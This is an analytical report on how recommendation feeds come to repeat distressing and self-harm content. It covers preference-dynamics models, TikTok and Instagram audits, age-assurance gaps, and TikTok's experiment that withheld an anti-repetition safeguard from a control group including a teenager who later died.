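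A recommender that learns from watch time may already pick up some signs that a user is vulnerable, even if it has no variable for vulnerability. But a score labelled "suicide risk: 0.8" is easier to search, copy and attach to a name than the hard-to-read numbers inside a ranking model.

The score would also often be wrong. Suppose 20,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 18,000 people in crisis and 49,000 who aren't, so almost three in four of the people it flags are not in crisis. It also misses 2,000 people in crisis, and if their scores are near zero, RankAid gives them almost no protection.

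Someone wrongly flagged would suffer limited harm if the label affected only their feed. They would get more comforting videos and less accurate recommendations. The harm would be more serious if the platform kept the label or used it elsewhere. A platform could reduce that risk by calculating *v* on the user's phone, deleting it after each session and barring other teams from using it, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the platform had done so.

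Asking users for their preferences avoids some of the guesswork, but the answers can also be sensitive. Someone who tells a feed to avoid self-harm content may reveal something about their past. If an outside company's language model processes the request, that company receives the information too. Oak and colleagues raise this concern about sending users' content to outside models and suggest that platforms run open models on their own servers. In their tests, the small open model Mistral 7B scored nearly 10% lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

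If a platform excludes suspected self-harm content for all protected users, such as every child, it doesn't have to estimate anyone's mental health. But more children then miss harmless videos about recovery than if the platform withheld suspected content only from those who seem distressed.

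## How feeds come to repeat distressing content

A feed could still show one sad video after another even if a filter caught every rule-breaking post, because the rules allow each of those videos. TikTok wrote in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that some content "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters".

### Allowed videos in large numbers

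Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes a confidential TikTok review of the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022. In the two weeks before his death, he had viewed more than 7,500 videos, of which 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle and 10% broke TikTok's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. These figures don't establish why he died. TikTok had placed him in a control group that didn't receive its new limits on repetition.

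If all the rule-breaking videos were among the sad ones, a perfect filter would have removed 10% of the feed, and 70% of the remaining videos would still have been sad.

The formal rule described earlier tests each item separately, so a hundred allowed videos about hopelessness count as harmless. But a long run of them, like the "binge periods" in the Molly Russell case, leaves little room for other content and may make hopelessness seem normal.

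### From one long view to a narrowed feed

A recommendation algorithm can send a user a hundred sad videos without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a user skips most videos after two seconds but watches one about loneliness for 30 seconds.

When a user watches a video about loneliness for 30 seconds, the app logs the viewing time and the recommender shifts its numerical description of the user slightly towards that video. At the next request, candidate retrieval selects items close to the new description, including more videos about loneliness. The ranking model predicts that the user will watch these for longer than other videos, so several reach the top of the list. The user now sees three such videos instead of one, and watches two of them. Each long view moves the description further towards videos about loneliness.

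A feed can record interest only in the videos it shows. As sad videos take up more places, the user has fewer chances to linger on football or cooking, so the feed collects less evidence that they would watch something else. Creators add another feedback loop, because they see which videos get views and make more like them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats users, creators and the recommender as one connected system in which several such loops reinforce each other, and notes that engineers have not traditionally designed recommenders that way.

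A feed can start repeating distressing content within an hour. According to Tom's Guide's *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed*, the Wall Street Journal set up a TikTok bot to act depressed, and after 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness and depression. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots that simulated an interest in gaming and food. Jamie and colleagues cite it for the finding that a distinct bubble can form within 200 videos. *AutoLike* (2025) presents software that learns by trial and error which actions most efficiently push a feed towards a chosen topic and mood, such as sad videos about mental health.

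### A model in which recommendations change taste

Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), several of them from Meta, ask in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* whether a recommender can contribute to harm even if it never recommends a harmful item.

In their model, the platform knows which items are harmful and leaves them all out. At each step, the user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and picks something from everything available, including harmful items elsewhere on the internet. As in X's retrieval system, the user and each item are lists of numbers, and an item's appeal, *s*, grows with their similarity. If the platform recommends a set of items *E*, then

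> P(accept) = *s*(*E*) / (*s*(*E*) + *c*)
>
> P(harm) = (1 − P(accept)) × *s*(harmful items) / *s*(all items)

A higher *c* means the user looks elsewhere more often. The platform tries to maximise P(accept) − λ × P(harm), where λ is the weight it gives to avoiding harm.

If a user's tastes never change, the last fraction in the harm formula is fixed, and the platform can reduce harm only by getting the user to accept more recommendations. Chee and colleagues prove that the usual policy of recommending the most appealing items is then optimal for every value of λ, so a company could add a very large penalty for harm to its objective and still make the same recommendations.

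The result changes once choices affect taste:

> new profile = β × original profile + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current profile

Each choice pulls the user's profile towards similar items with strength α, while β sets how strongly the profile is pulled back towards the user's original taste. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the profile has exactly one resting point, and they measure harm at that point.

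In an invented example, a platform can recommend either sad songs, which the user accepts 80% of the time, or other music, which they accept 75% of the time. For simplicity, these rates stay fixed.

| Recommendation | Harmful share of the user's other choices at first | P(harm) at first | Harmful share after months | P(harm) after months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad songs | 10% | 2% | 30% | 6% |
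| Other music | 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 1.25% |

A policy that assumes a user's taste doesn't change recommends the sad songs, which at first look better for both clicks and safety. After months of listening to them, the user is nearly five times as likely to choose something harmful as they would have been after listening to the other music.

Updating the profile regularly doesn't solve the problem. Chee and colleagues studied a method that finds the best recommendations for a user's current taste, calculates the taste that results, and repeats. Each round treats taste as fixed, so λ still has no effect. They prove that there is no limit to how far this method can fall short of the best policy. A platform that retrains its models on fresh logs and then ranks by current interests does something similar.

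The paper's method calculates how a change in the recommendations would alter the user's eventual taste. The researchers tested it on films, using real ratings to build profiles for 100 users in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if its parental guide rated any category "severe". Compared with a policy based only on the user's original taste, the method lowered the chance of a harmful choice by about 15% to 31%, depending on the genre. In science fiction, that chance fell from 5.4% to 3.7%, while acceptance of recommendations rose from 75% to 81%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is in the combined objective and is relative to random recommendations, which no platform uses.

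These tests used a model to simulate users' reactions. In the main tests, harmful films influenced users' tastes only half as strongly as harmless ones. The advantage shrank when the researchers increased that influence, which is a concern if distressing videos hold distressed people's attention especially well. Real filters also miss some harmful items, so a feed can supply some of those that the model treats as coming from outside the feed.

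### What later models have added

A penalty for harm may need to persist after the harm subsides. In *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, Hiremath (2026) simulated content spreading through a 250-node network, let the activity settle, and then reintroduced the same content. In a comparison system that recorded past harm but didn't use it to change how content spread, the second wave reached 98% of the first wave's peak. When past harm made the affected parts of the network persistently harder to reach, the second wave reached 33%, and the system kept 82% of its performance on its main task. In a feed, the equivalent would be a user who recovers from a bad fortnight, then receives the same run of videos when one of them reappears two months later.

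*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lets users refuse recommendations as their opinions change, and looks for policies that limit how far those opinions drift. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite research showing that fixed penalties can fail, or even increase long-term harm, when preferences evolve. Their RankAid formula adjusts the penalty to the user's vulnerability, but doesn't account for the possibility that earlier recommendations increased that vulnerability.

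### The 2026 TikTok audit

Jamie and colleagues tested the loop with mental health content on TikTok's live feed from 1 to 7 January 2026. They created 30 new accounts with US internet addresses and assigned five to each of six conditions, which combined two kinds of search with three ways of watching.

On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress and the other half for help or advice. Every account watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each. After that, the accounts only scrolled through the For You page, at 40 videos a day, without liking or following anything. A language model classified each video as about mental health or not, which took about seven seconds. "Engaged" accounts then watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. "Avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched every video for six to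 eight seconds.

The audit collected 8,727 videos. The table shows how many the model labelled as mental health content and how many as potentially harmful.

| Behaviour | Search | Mental health content | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% |
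| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% |

All the accounts started with similar levels of mental health content. On the second day, the level fell sharply for the avoidant and passive accounts and then stayed low. For the engaged accounts, it rose for several days before levelling off.

Searching for help changed the mix of videos but not the amount. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive than potentially harmful videos, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful than supportive ones. But searching for help did not reliably protect accounts, which still received potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes a similar problem with eating disorders, where recommenders may associate recovery content with content that promotes the disorder. Training a recommender on watch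 time does little to make it separate the two.

The paper's "potentially harmful" category is much broader than the UK's primary priority content. Its largest groups were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity" (cheerful messages that dismiss real distress). Suicide and self-harm content was somewhat less common. The labels were only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of about 65% for harmful content. A separate column in the paper lists the harmful share of the engaged accounts' For You videos as above 40%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because search results made up only about 5% of all the videos.

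In a check of 100 videos, the model identified every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it labelled as mental health content were about mental health. Those rates fit 12 correct labels and seven false ones, which would mean it mislabelled about 8% of unrelated videos. Correcting for this lowers the share of mental health videos to about 40% for engaged accounts, 9% to 13% for passive accounts and 3% to 5% for avoidant accounts. These are rough estimates because the sample is small. They make the effect of watching look stronger, but they weaken the finding that mental health content persists after someone avoids it.

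Jamie and colleagues acknowledge the classifier's errors and argue that they should matter less for comparisons between conditions. They also point out that four search phrases can't represent everything users might intend, that the seven-second pause is artificial, and that a week with new accounts is weak evidence about established ones. The pause probably affected the avoidant accounts most, since pausing for seven seconds may itself look like interest. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date, so the percentages may already have changed.

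### Limits on repetition

By 2021, TikTok's feed avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. That year, the company announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups, a practice often called dispersal. It said it was also trying to recognise when most of what someone watched covered a narrow range of subjects, such as loneliness or weight loss. It gave no figures for either effort.

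In November 2023, YouTube announced limits on repeatedly recommending videos to teenagers if the videos compare physical features, idealise certain body types or fitness levels, or show social aggression such as intimidation. The list didn't include sadness or hopelessness, and YouTube didn't say how many repeats it would allow.

A limit of this kind can be written as a rule about sequences, with at most *k* videos on a theme in any *n* consecutive videos:

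> for every position *t* in the user's feed: theme(*t* − *n* + 1) + … + theme(*t*) ≤ *k*

Here theme(*j*) is 1 if the *j*th video is on the theme and 0 if it isn't. TikTok's rule about creators sets *k* = 1 and *n* = 2. A rule about sadness with the same values would still allow every other video to be sad.

The rule limits only videos that have been labelled with the theme. Suppose a user's top 100 candidates are all sad, the classifier labels 70 of them, and the rule allows two labelled videos in every ten. The other 30 are not limited, so the first 38 videos in the feed can all be sad, with 30 unlabelled and 8 labelled.

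Judging by the model's scores in the TikTok audit, a broad theme is easier to detect than harm. But limiting how often a feed shows anything about mental health also spaces out supportive videos that users may have searched for. Users still lose less than they would if the feed excluded the whole theme, because a recovery diary, for example, would still appear, only less often.

The system also has to keep count of what it has shown from one visit to the next. If the count restarts whenever the user opens the app, someone who watches five videos at a time can get two sad ones on each visit, or 40%, under a rule meant to allow 20%. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes a proposal in a TikTok document to lower the rank of categories a user has already watched that day, to prevent boredom. That viewing history would be kept after the user closes the app but might not last until the next day, and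 Hiremath's simulations suggest that a safety rule needs a longer one. Keeping a longer history, however, means storing a record of how much distressing material each person has seen.

Someone has to choose the limit, *k*. The audits count videos but don't measure mood, so they can't show how many sad videos are too many, and the answer probably differs between people. A limit on the share of sad videos can still allow a large total. At about 535 videos a day, the rate in the Nasca review, a limit of two in ten would permit 107 sad videos daily, though that is far fewer than the roughly 390 implied by the review. If the total matters, a platform would also need a daily maximum.

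Little public evidence shows how well dispersal works. Four years after TikTok's announcement, mental health content still made up 45% of what the audit's engaged accounts received, and the Molly Rose Foundation's test accounts received long runs of harmful videos in 2025. TikTok's limits may cover narrower themes, allow a higher *k* or miss many videos. Some test accounts may have been in control groups. The fall from the Wall Street Journal's 93% to the audit's 45% isn't evidence of improvement, because the two tests used different bots and definitions.

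### Resets, word filters and "not interested"

Platforms also give users ways to interrupt the loop. On TikTok, users can mark a video "Not interested", block words or hashtags, or refresh the feed. Instagram announced a similar reset in November 2024.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the "Not interested" button by copying one account's viewing history to several others, so that the copies differed only in what they did next. Among accounts trained on cooking, those that kept watching cooking videos received 30.5% cooking videos, and those that skipped them received 16%. Those that marked them "Not interested" received 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no cooking history. In 10 of 15 longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did.

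The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. It came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button. So a user who has avoided a subject for weeks can bring it back by watching it on a single evening when they feel low.

The "not interested" button worked well for software that pressed it every time. People have to find it, in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video, and then keep using it. Few may do so, since most people in the Kuaishou records that De Toni and colleagues studied gave no negative feedback. Under measure E3 of the UK code, large services should act on children's negative feedback, but a child who can't look away from a video is unlikely to mark it "not interested".

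Kaplan and colleagues didn't test word filters or the reset. A word filter has the same weaknesses as the keyword lists that platforms use for detection. A reset clears the history that drives retrieval, but a few long views can start the loop again.

Users also can't easily tell whether a reset has worked, because feeds change all the time anyway. New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a version of the reset that did nothing (Novak Jones, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, 2026). TikTok rejects the allegations and says that it regularly tests features to see how they work in the real world (Tech Times UK, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*, 2026).

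## How the system decides which users are protected

Some safety rules, such as Meta's Recommendation Guidelines, apply to every user. Others, such as YouTube's age restrictions, apply only to minors, so the software has to classify the viewer as well as the video:

> drop *i* from the feed of *u* if *c*(*i*) ≥ *t* and *m*(*u*) = 1

The value *m*(*u*) is 1 if the platform treats user *u* as a minor. Platforms set it using the user's declared age, an estimate based on the user's behaviour, or an age check, and each of these can be wrong.

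### Declared age

Most accounts start with a date of birth that nobody checks. The big platforms set a minimum age of 13, so younger children have a reason to enter a false date. MLex's *70 percent of UK children under 13 use online platforms* (2025) reports Ofcom's finding that 40% of under-13s had a profile on a social media app.

The error continues as the child grows up. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report on Instagram by campaigners and researchers, gives the example of a 10-year-old who signs up as a 13-year-old. When the child is 15, Instagram treats them as 18, so they lose the protections for minors three years early.

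### Age inferred from behaviour

A platform can also use a model to estimate age from people's activity and account details. In April 2025 Meta said it was starting to use AI in the US to find accounts that listed an adult birthday but probably belonged to teenagers, and to move them to its teen settings.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined nine social media services, four of which relied mainly on such models. All four could require a stronger check if the model's estimate was uncertain or if a user tried to change their age. Ofcom compared the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used it. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that their models may have missed many children. The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in, while the services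 mostly counted accounts.

Inferring a user's age also takes time, because the model needs some activity to analyse. A 14-year-old who claims to be an adult at sign-up may therefore get an adult feed for their first sessions, and a feed can narrow around distressing content within an hour.

### Verified age and the UK standard

UK law uses the term "highly effective age assurance" for a check that is highly effective at correctly determining whether a particular user is a child. In Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), which the regulator updated in September 2026, such a check has to meet four criteria:

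- **Technical accuracy:** it gives correct results in laboratory tests.
- **Robustness:** it also works in real conditions.
- **Reliability:** its results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it avoids or minimises bias between groups.

None of the criteria sets a minimum percentage of correct results. Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet the standard, including matching a face to photo ID, estimating age from a face, and checks through a bank, credit card or mobile network. It does not accept a user's own statement of their age, a debit card, or terms of service that forbid children to use the service.

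The Act requires these checks for primary priority content only if a service's terms allow at least one kind of that content, such as pornography. Ofcom's code also recommends them for services that ban all such content but can't currently remove it.

Age checks can also be wrong. If software overestimates a 17-year-old's age by a year, the teenager passes as an adult. Ofcom therefore recommends a "challenge age" above 18, so that anyone who looks younger than, say, 21 has to prove their age another way. This stops more minors but inconveniences more young adults. Five social media services in Ofcom's sample checked users' ages before showing them adult content. All five offered facial age estimation, but four had no challenge age. Ofcom also wants services to use liveness detection, which makes it harder for a child to pass by holding up a photograph of an adult.

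According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 5% of children told Ofcom that they had bypassed an age check, and 16% thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months. VPNs can make users appear to be in a country without age checks, but people also use them for other reasons.

### How missed minors weaken a filter

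Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful items for users it treats as minors and none for adults, and the platform treats a fifth of minors as adults. If all minors would otherwise have the same exposure, the filter stops

> 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%

of the harmful items that minors would have seen. Even this is a maximum, because late labels and failed lookups would reduce it further.

The remaining exposure to harmful videos is very uneven. If 1,000 minors would each see 20 harmful videos without a filter, the 800 whom the platform recognises as minors see an average of one each with it. The other 200 still see all 20, so they account for 4,000 of the 4,800 harmful views that remain.

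A perfect classifier would raise the overall figure only to 80%, because it would do nothing for the 200 missed minors. Halving the number of missed minors would raise the figure to 85.5%. If the missed minors were also drawn to harmful content and would have seen twice as much of it as the others, the filter would stop only 63% of it.

### Whether a younger declared age changes the feed

A platform can know a user's age and still fail to act on it. Researchers have tested this by creating accounts with different declared ages and comparing their feeds.

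For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues set up accounts with declared ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels. They used some accounts only to scroll, playing each video for about 20 seconds. On TikTok and YouTube, they used other accounts to search twice as well, once for ordinary terms and once for slightly risky ones. They labelled 3,000 videos by hand, and the table shows the share they judged harmful.

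| Platform | Behaviour | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Scrolling only | 15% | 8.17% |
| YouTube | Scrolling and searching | 8% | 8.33% |
| TikTok | Scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok | Scrolling and searching | 7.83% | 4.67% |

On Instagram, where accounts only scrolled, the younger accounts also received more harmful videos. Mild hate speech made up 5% of their videos, compared with 1.33% for the older accounts. Among accounts that only scrolled, the 13-year-olds received their first harmful video after an average of about three minutes on YouTube and four on TikTok.

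The study groups self-harm with eating disorders and dangerous challenges under "mental and behavioural health" and doesn't give a separate figure for it. Low-severity videos in this category made up 5.17% of what the younger YouTube accounts saw while only scrolling, compared with 3% for the older ones. On TikTok the figures were 1.33% and 0.67%. The researchers rated none of the category's videos in the 13-year-olds' feeds as high severity. One of their low-severity examples was a comic sketch about an online challenge, so the YouTube figures are weak evidence about self-harm content.

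The definition of harm was broad and included spam, misinformation and some parodies. YouTube required parental supervision for the younger accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive setting, so the 15% applies to a feed with little parental control. Each researcher managed a separate set of accounts, and a second person reviewed only the videos that the first had labelled harmful. A stricter first labeller could therefore have raised the figures for particular accounts.

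The number of accounts was also small. The percentages are consistent with 600 videos for each combination of platform, age and behaviour. The paper describes 300, so the researchers may have pooled two sets of accounts. Even with 600 videos, chance could explain the gap between the ages on TikTok when accounts only scrolled, though it is a less likely explanation for the gap on YouTube. The results give no sign that declaring a younger age made these feeds much safer, but they don't establish that it makes a feed worse.

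In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) used more accounts but a weaker way of labelling videos. For four days in Italy, they ran ten accounts with a declared age of 13 and ten with a declared age just over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos. GPT-4o judged each video from its written description alone. By that measure, the median share of harmful videos was 2.3% for the youth accounts and 3.4% for the adult ones, though two youth accounts reached about 14% and 25%. When one account of each age searched for risky subjects, the shares were almost the same, at 27.91% and 28.44%. None of the search terms concerned suicide or self-harm.

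The paper concludes that TikTok may not meaningfully distinguish between the age groups, but in its manual check, native speakers found harmful content in 15 of 50 videos from youth accounts and 26 of 50 from adult accounts. Half of these 100 videos came from searches. The native speakers agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's harmful labels. The sample is small, and the labellers agreed with each other only moderately, but the check suggests that TikTok's protections may have had some effect that the automated labels missed.

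*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, a study of Douyin and Kwai, found that accounts with declared ages of 13, 15 and 17 received similar shares of harmful videos, with no consistent trend by age. Because identity rules applied to users under 14, the researchers had to set the youngest profiles to 14. The study had no adult accounts, so it can't show whether the apps treat minors and adults differently.

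The researchers' classifier labelled 6.11% of the 168,165 videos in the accounts' standard feeds as harmful. Self-injury and extreme body modification made up 3.8% of the harmful videos, or about one in 440 of all videos. This category covered acts by minors, so it would miss a run of hopeless quotes or an adult encouraging suicide.

Both apps also have a Youth Mode. The classifier found no harmful videos among 8,551 shown with this mode on. It missed 8% of harmful videos in its own test, so it may have missed a few here, but the difference from the standard feed is very large. In the researchers' survey of 683 Chinese teenagers, however, only 41.5% of those aged 12 to 13 and 30.6% of those aged 16 to 17 used Youth Mode. Most of the others found it unnecessary, dull or too restrictive. Even if Youth Mode blocks every harmful video, it can prevent only about 31% of harmful views in the older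 group, assuming that users and non-users would otherwise see the same number. That is far less than the imperfect filter prevents in the earlier example.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Instagram avoids low uptake by making its protections automatic. In September 2024 Meta announced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, limit who can message the user, and apply the strictest setting for sensitive content in Reels and other recommendations. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

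In April 2025 Meta announced an AI search for teenagers whose profiles list adult birthdays, meant to bring more of them into these accounts. In July it gave teenagers more information about accounts that message them and a way to block and report an account in one tap, according to AP News' *Meta launches new teen safety features, removes 635,000 accounts that sexualize children* (2025). The July changes concerned contact with strangers, not the feed.

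Between March and July 2025, the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar and researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for Instagram. They created accounts for invented teenagers, parents and hostile adults, then tried to trigger or evade each feature. Fairplay reports that they rated 30 features as ineffective or no longer available. Nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised.

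All eight features for sensitive content received a red rating. Even with the strictest setting on, Instagram recommended content promoting self-harm to the teenage accounts. Its search box suggested terms and accounts related to suicide and eating disorders, and after a tester opened such material, Reels and other parts of the app began recommending more of it. Linked parent accounts showed no sign of this. Of the eight features related to age checks or Teen Accounts themselves, four were red, three partly effective and one fully effective.

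The ratings count a discontinued reminder to take a break the same as a failed self-harm filter, so the total of 30 is a poor measure of the risk. The report also describes what the accounts received without giving a rate, so it can't show whether a teenager sees less harmful content in a Teen Account than in an adult one. But a filter that lets through self-harm content in a simple test clearly fails to exclude it as promised.

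In the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*, Béjar called the tools mostly "ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed". Meta called a separate survey-based report on Teen Accounts "deeply subjective" and said it was based on a misunderstanding of how the tools work, according to TIME. When the Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that Instagram recommended sexual videos to teenage test accounts, Meta dismissed the test as an artificial experiment that didn't match how teenagers use the app. That is a fair objection to using test accounts to estimate typical exposure, but it doesn't explain why a filter failed when tested.

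### Protecting everyone until a check shows they are adults

A platform can also treat every user as a minor until a check shows otherwise, as in measure E1 of the UK code. Ofcom likewise requires services that infer age to protect anyone their model hasn't yet classified, even if that person has declared an adult age.

When a service protects everyone who hasn't passed an age check, missing information leads to restrictions on adults instead of leaving minors unprotected. In an invented example, a service has 20,000 minors and 80,000 adults. If 2% of the minors wrongly pass the check, a filter that stops 95% of harmful items stops about 93% for minors as a group, instead of 76%. But if 30% of the adults never take the check, 24,000 of them get a feed designed for children.

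That is a loss for some adults, such as those recovering from self-harm who want to see other people's recovery stories. They may also be especially reluctant to give an identity document or a face scan to an app that already has a record of which mental health videos they watch. Other adults have no suitable document, or the software underestimates their age. Ofcom found that many services offered no way to appeal against a wrong result.

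Age inference requires less of users but involves more monitoring, because the platform has to keep analysing everyone's behaviour. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have passed a robust age check, if the service can show that it is necessary, proportionate and effective. The ICO doesn't accept it as a substitute for a robust check on services that ban under-13s. A single check can be less intrusive if the service keeps only the result and deletes the document or scan.

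Cost is probably not the main obstacle to age checks. The services that Ofcom studied paid outside companies a median of about six pence per check, and the 32 services in its sample carried out more than 69 million checks in total between July and December 2025. So far, children do not report seeing less harmful content. In Ofcom's surveys, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing some in the previous four weeks when asked in spring 2025, before the duties took effect, and 73% did when asked in November and December. These figures cover many kinds of harm and depend on memory. Even when a service knows a child's correct age, it protects the child only if it also detects the harmful content and keeps it out of the feed.

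## How safeguards are tested and switched off in experiments

An experiment may switch off a platform's rule limiting distressing videos for a user's account, even when the platform has identified the user as 14 and the video as distressing.

### How a change reaches users

Engineers seldom release a change to everyone at once. They put the new code on the servers behind a flag, a setting that controls whether the code runs for a given user. Typically, the software combines the user's account number with the experiment's name and converts the result into an effectively random number from 0 to 99. If the company wants 90% of users to have the change, it turns the flag on for numbers 0 to 89. An account always gets the same number in the same experiment, so its user stays in one group until someone changes the settings.

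This adds another condition to the enforced rule:

> apply the safeguard to the feed of *u* only if flag(*u*) = 1

The company randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the change, or a control group, which does not. The groups should therefore be similar in age, mood and habits, so any clear difference between them is probably due to the change. The company compares them on its launch metrics, such as watch time, advertising revenue and daily active users (the number of people who open the app on a given day), then decides whether to launch the change. After a launch, it can keep some users, called a holdout group, on the old version to measure the effect over months. TikTok calls this comparison a backtest.

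When a company tests a safeguard with a holdout group, the people in that group go without it and see no notice on their screens that it is missing. A company can also run many holdouts at once. If it has 20 safeguards and withholds each from an independently chosen 1% of users, about 18% of users lack at least one.

### TikTok's 10% holdout

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos. Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* points out that the announcement didn't mention a plan to withhold the feature from millions of people. By early 2022, TikTok had given the new safeguard to 90% of its US users and withheld it from the other 10%, about 15 million people. This became public in August 2026, when Carville (2026) described a confidential company document in Bloomberg Businessweek's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From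 Millions*.

In March 2023, after Businessweek asked TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died in February 2022, the company's safety and algorithm teams wrote a 14-page review reconstructing what TikTok had shown him. They found that his account had been in the control group since 25 January 2022, when the system selected it at random. They wrote that TikTok's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". They described deciding how many users to leave out as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

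Of the 7,563 videos from Nasca's last two weeks, 73% had sad themes but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke the rules. Removing every rule-breaking video would therefore have left a feed in which about 81% of the videos had sad themes. Nasca often searched for sports and comedy, but he also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness. The teams thought those songs had probably led the algorithm to recommend more such content.

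The review recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping the same users in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update added that even a group a tenth the size had left at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard. That is more than a tenth of 15 million, perhaps because TikTok had grown or because different users had passed through the group.

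TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended. It said it had since refined the way it runs such tests, but didn't explain how.

### What one account can show

TikTok staff wrote the review for internal use, so it is strong evidence that a known safeguard was off for Nasca because of an experiment. Nobody chose him individually, and nothing published suggests that staff knew at the time what his feed contained. But TikTok did not exclude minors from the control group. If it selected accounts at random from all its users, the group included about a tenth of its American teenagers.

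The review doesn't show how well the safeguard worked. That would require comparing the feeds of many users in both groups, and TikTok hasn't published one. With the safeguard on, Nasca might have seen far fewer distressing videos or nearly as many. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a blog post critical of the company, accepts that users of the newer version probably still saw depressive material.

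No one can know whether Nasca would have lived if the safeguard had been on. A friend recalled to Businessweek a year later that Nasca had stopped sharing funny videos and begun sending ones about suicide around the time of the selection. A change in his mood could also have affected what he watched and shared.

It is also unclear whether TikTok withheld the safeguard from Nasca or took it away. Carville first reported that the control group kept the old version of the app. Two weeks later, Carville's *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* reported that the company had switched the safeguard off for these users. If Nasca's account had the safeguard before 25 January, the experiment removed it.

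### TikTok's answers

In May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok answered written questions from a congressional committee, including a request to list all cases in which A/B tests of its algorithm had harmed users. TikTok listed none and replied that its Community Guidelines apply to everyone, including people in tests. Even if that was true, the guidelines allowed most of the videos Nasca saw, and the safeguard meant to limit their repetition did not apply to everyone. TikTok also described its strategies against filter bubbles but didn't mention the backtest.

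On 19 August 2026, the senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions (US Senate letter, 2026). They asked how many minors were in each group of the experiment, which metrics TikTok used and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. They also asked what it had learned about the safeguard's effectiveness, and whether it still withholds protections from minors to measure the effect on its business. The senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common, but accused TikTok of "trying to put the price tag on safety".

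They set a deadline of 1 September. The next day, Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was demanding answers. TikTok doesn't appear to have published a reply to the letter since.

TikTok has responded in court to New York's attorney general, who added the experiment to an existing lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience". It denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. The denial is reasonable if TikTok means less safe than before the change. But if the safeguard works, the control group is less safe than the other 90% of users.

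### How many people a test needs

A larger control group lets a company detect smaller changes. If *p* is the share of users who are active on a given day, and the two groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, then

> smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

The factor 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no change. The table assumes that TikTok had 150 million US users and that 60% of them, or 90 million, were active each day.

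| Control group | People without the safeguard | Smallest detectable change | Equivalent in daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.35 percentage points | 530,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.11 percentage points | 170,000 |
| 10% | 15 million | 0.04 percentage points | 56,000 |

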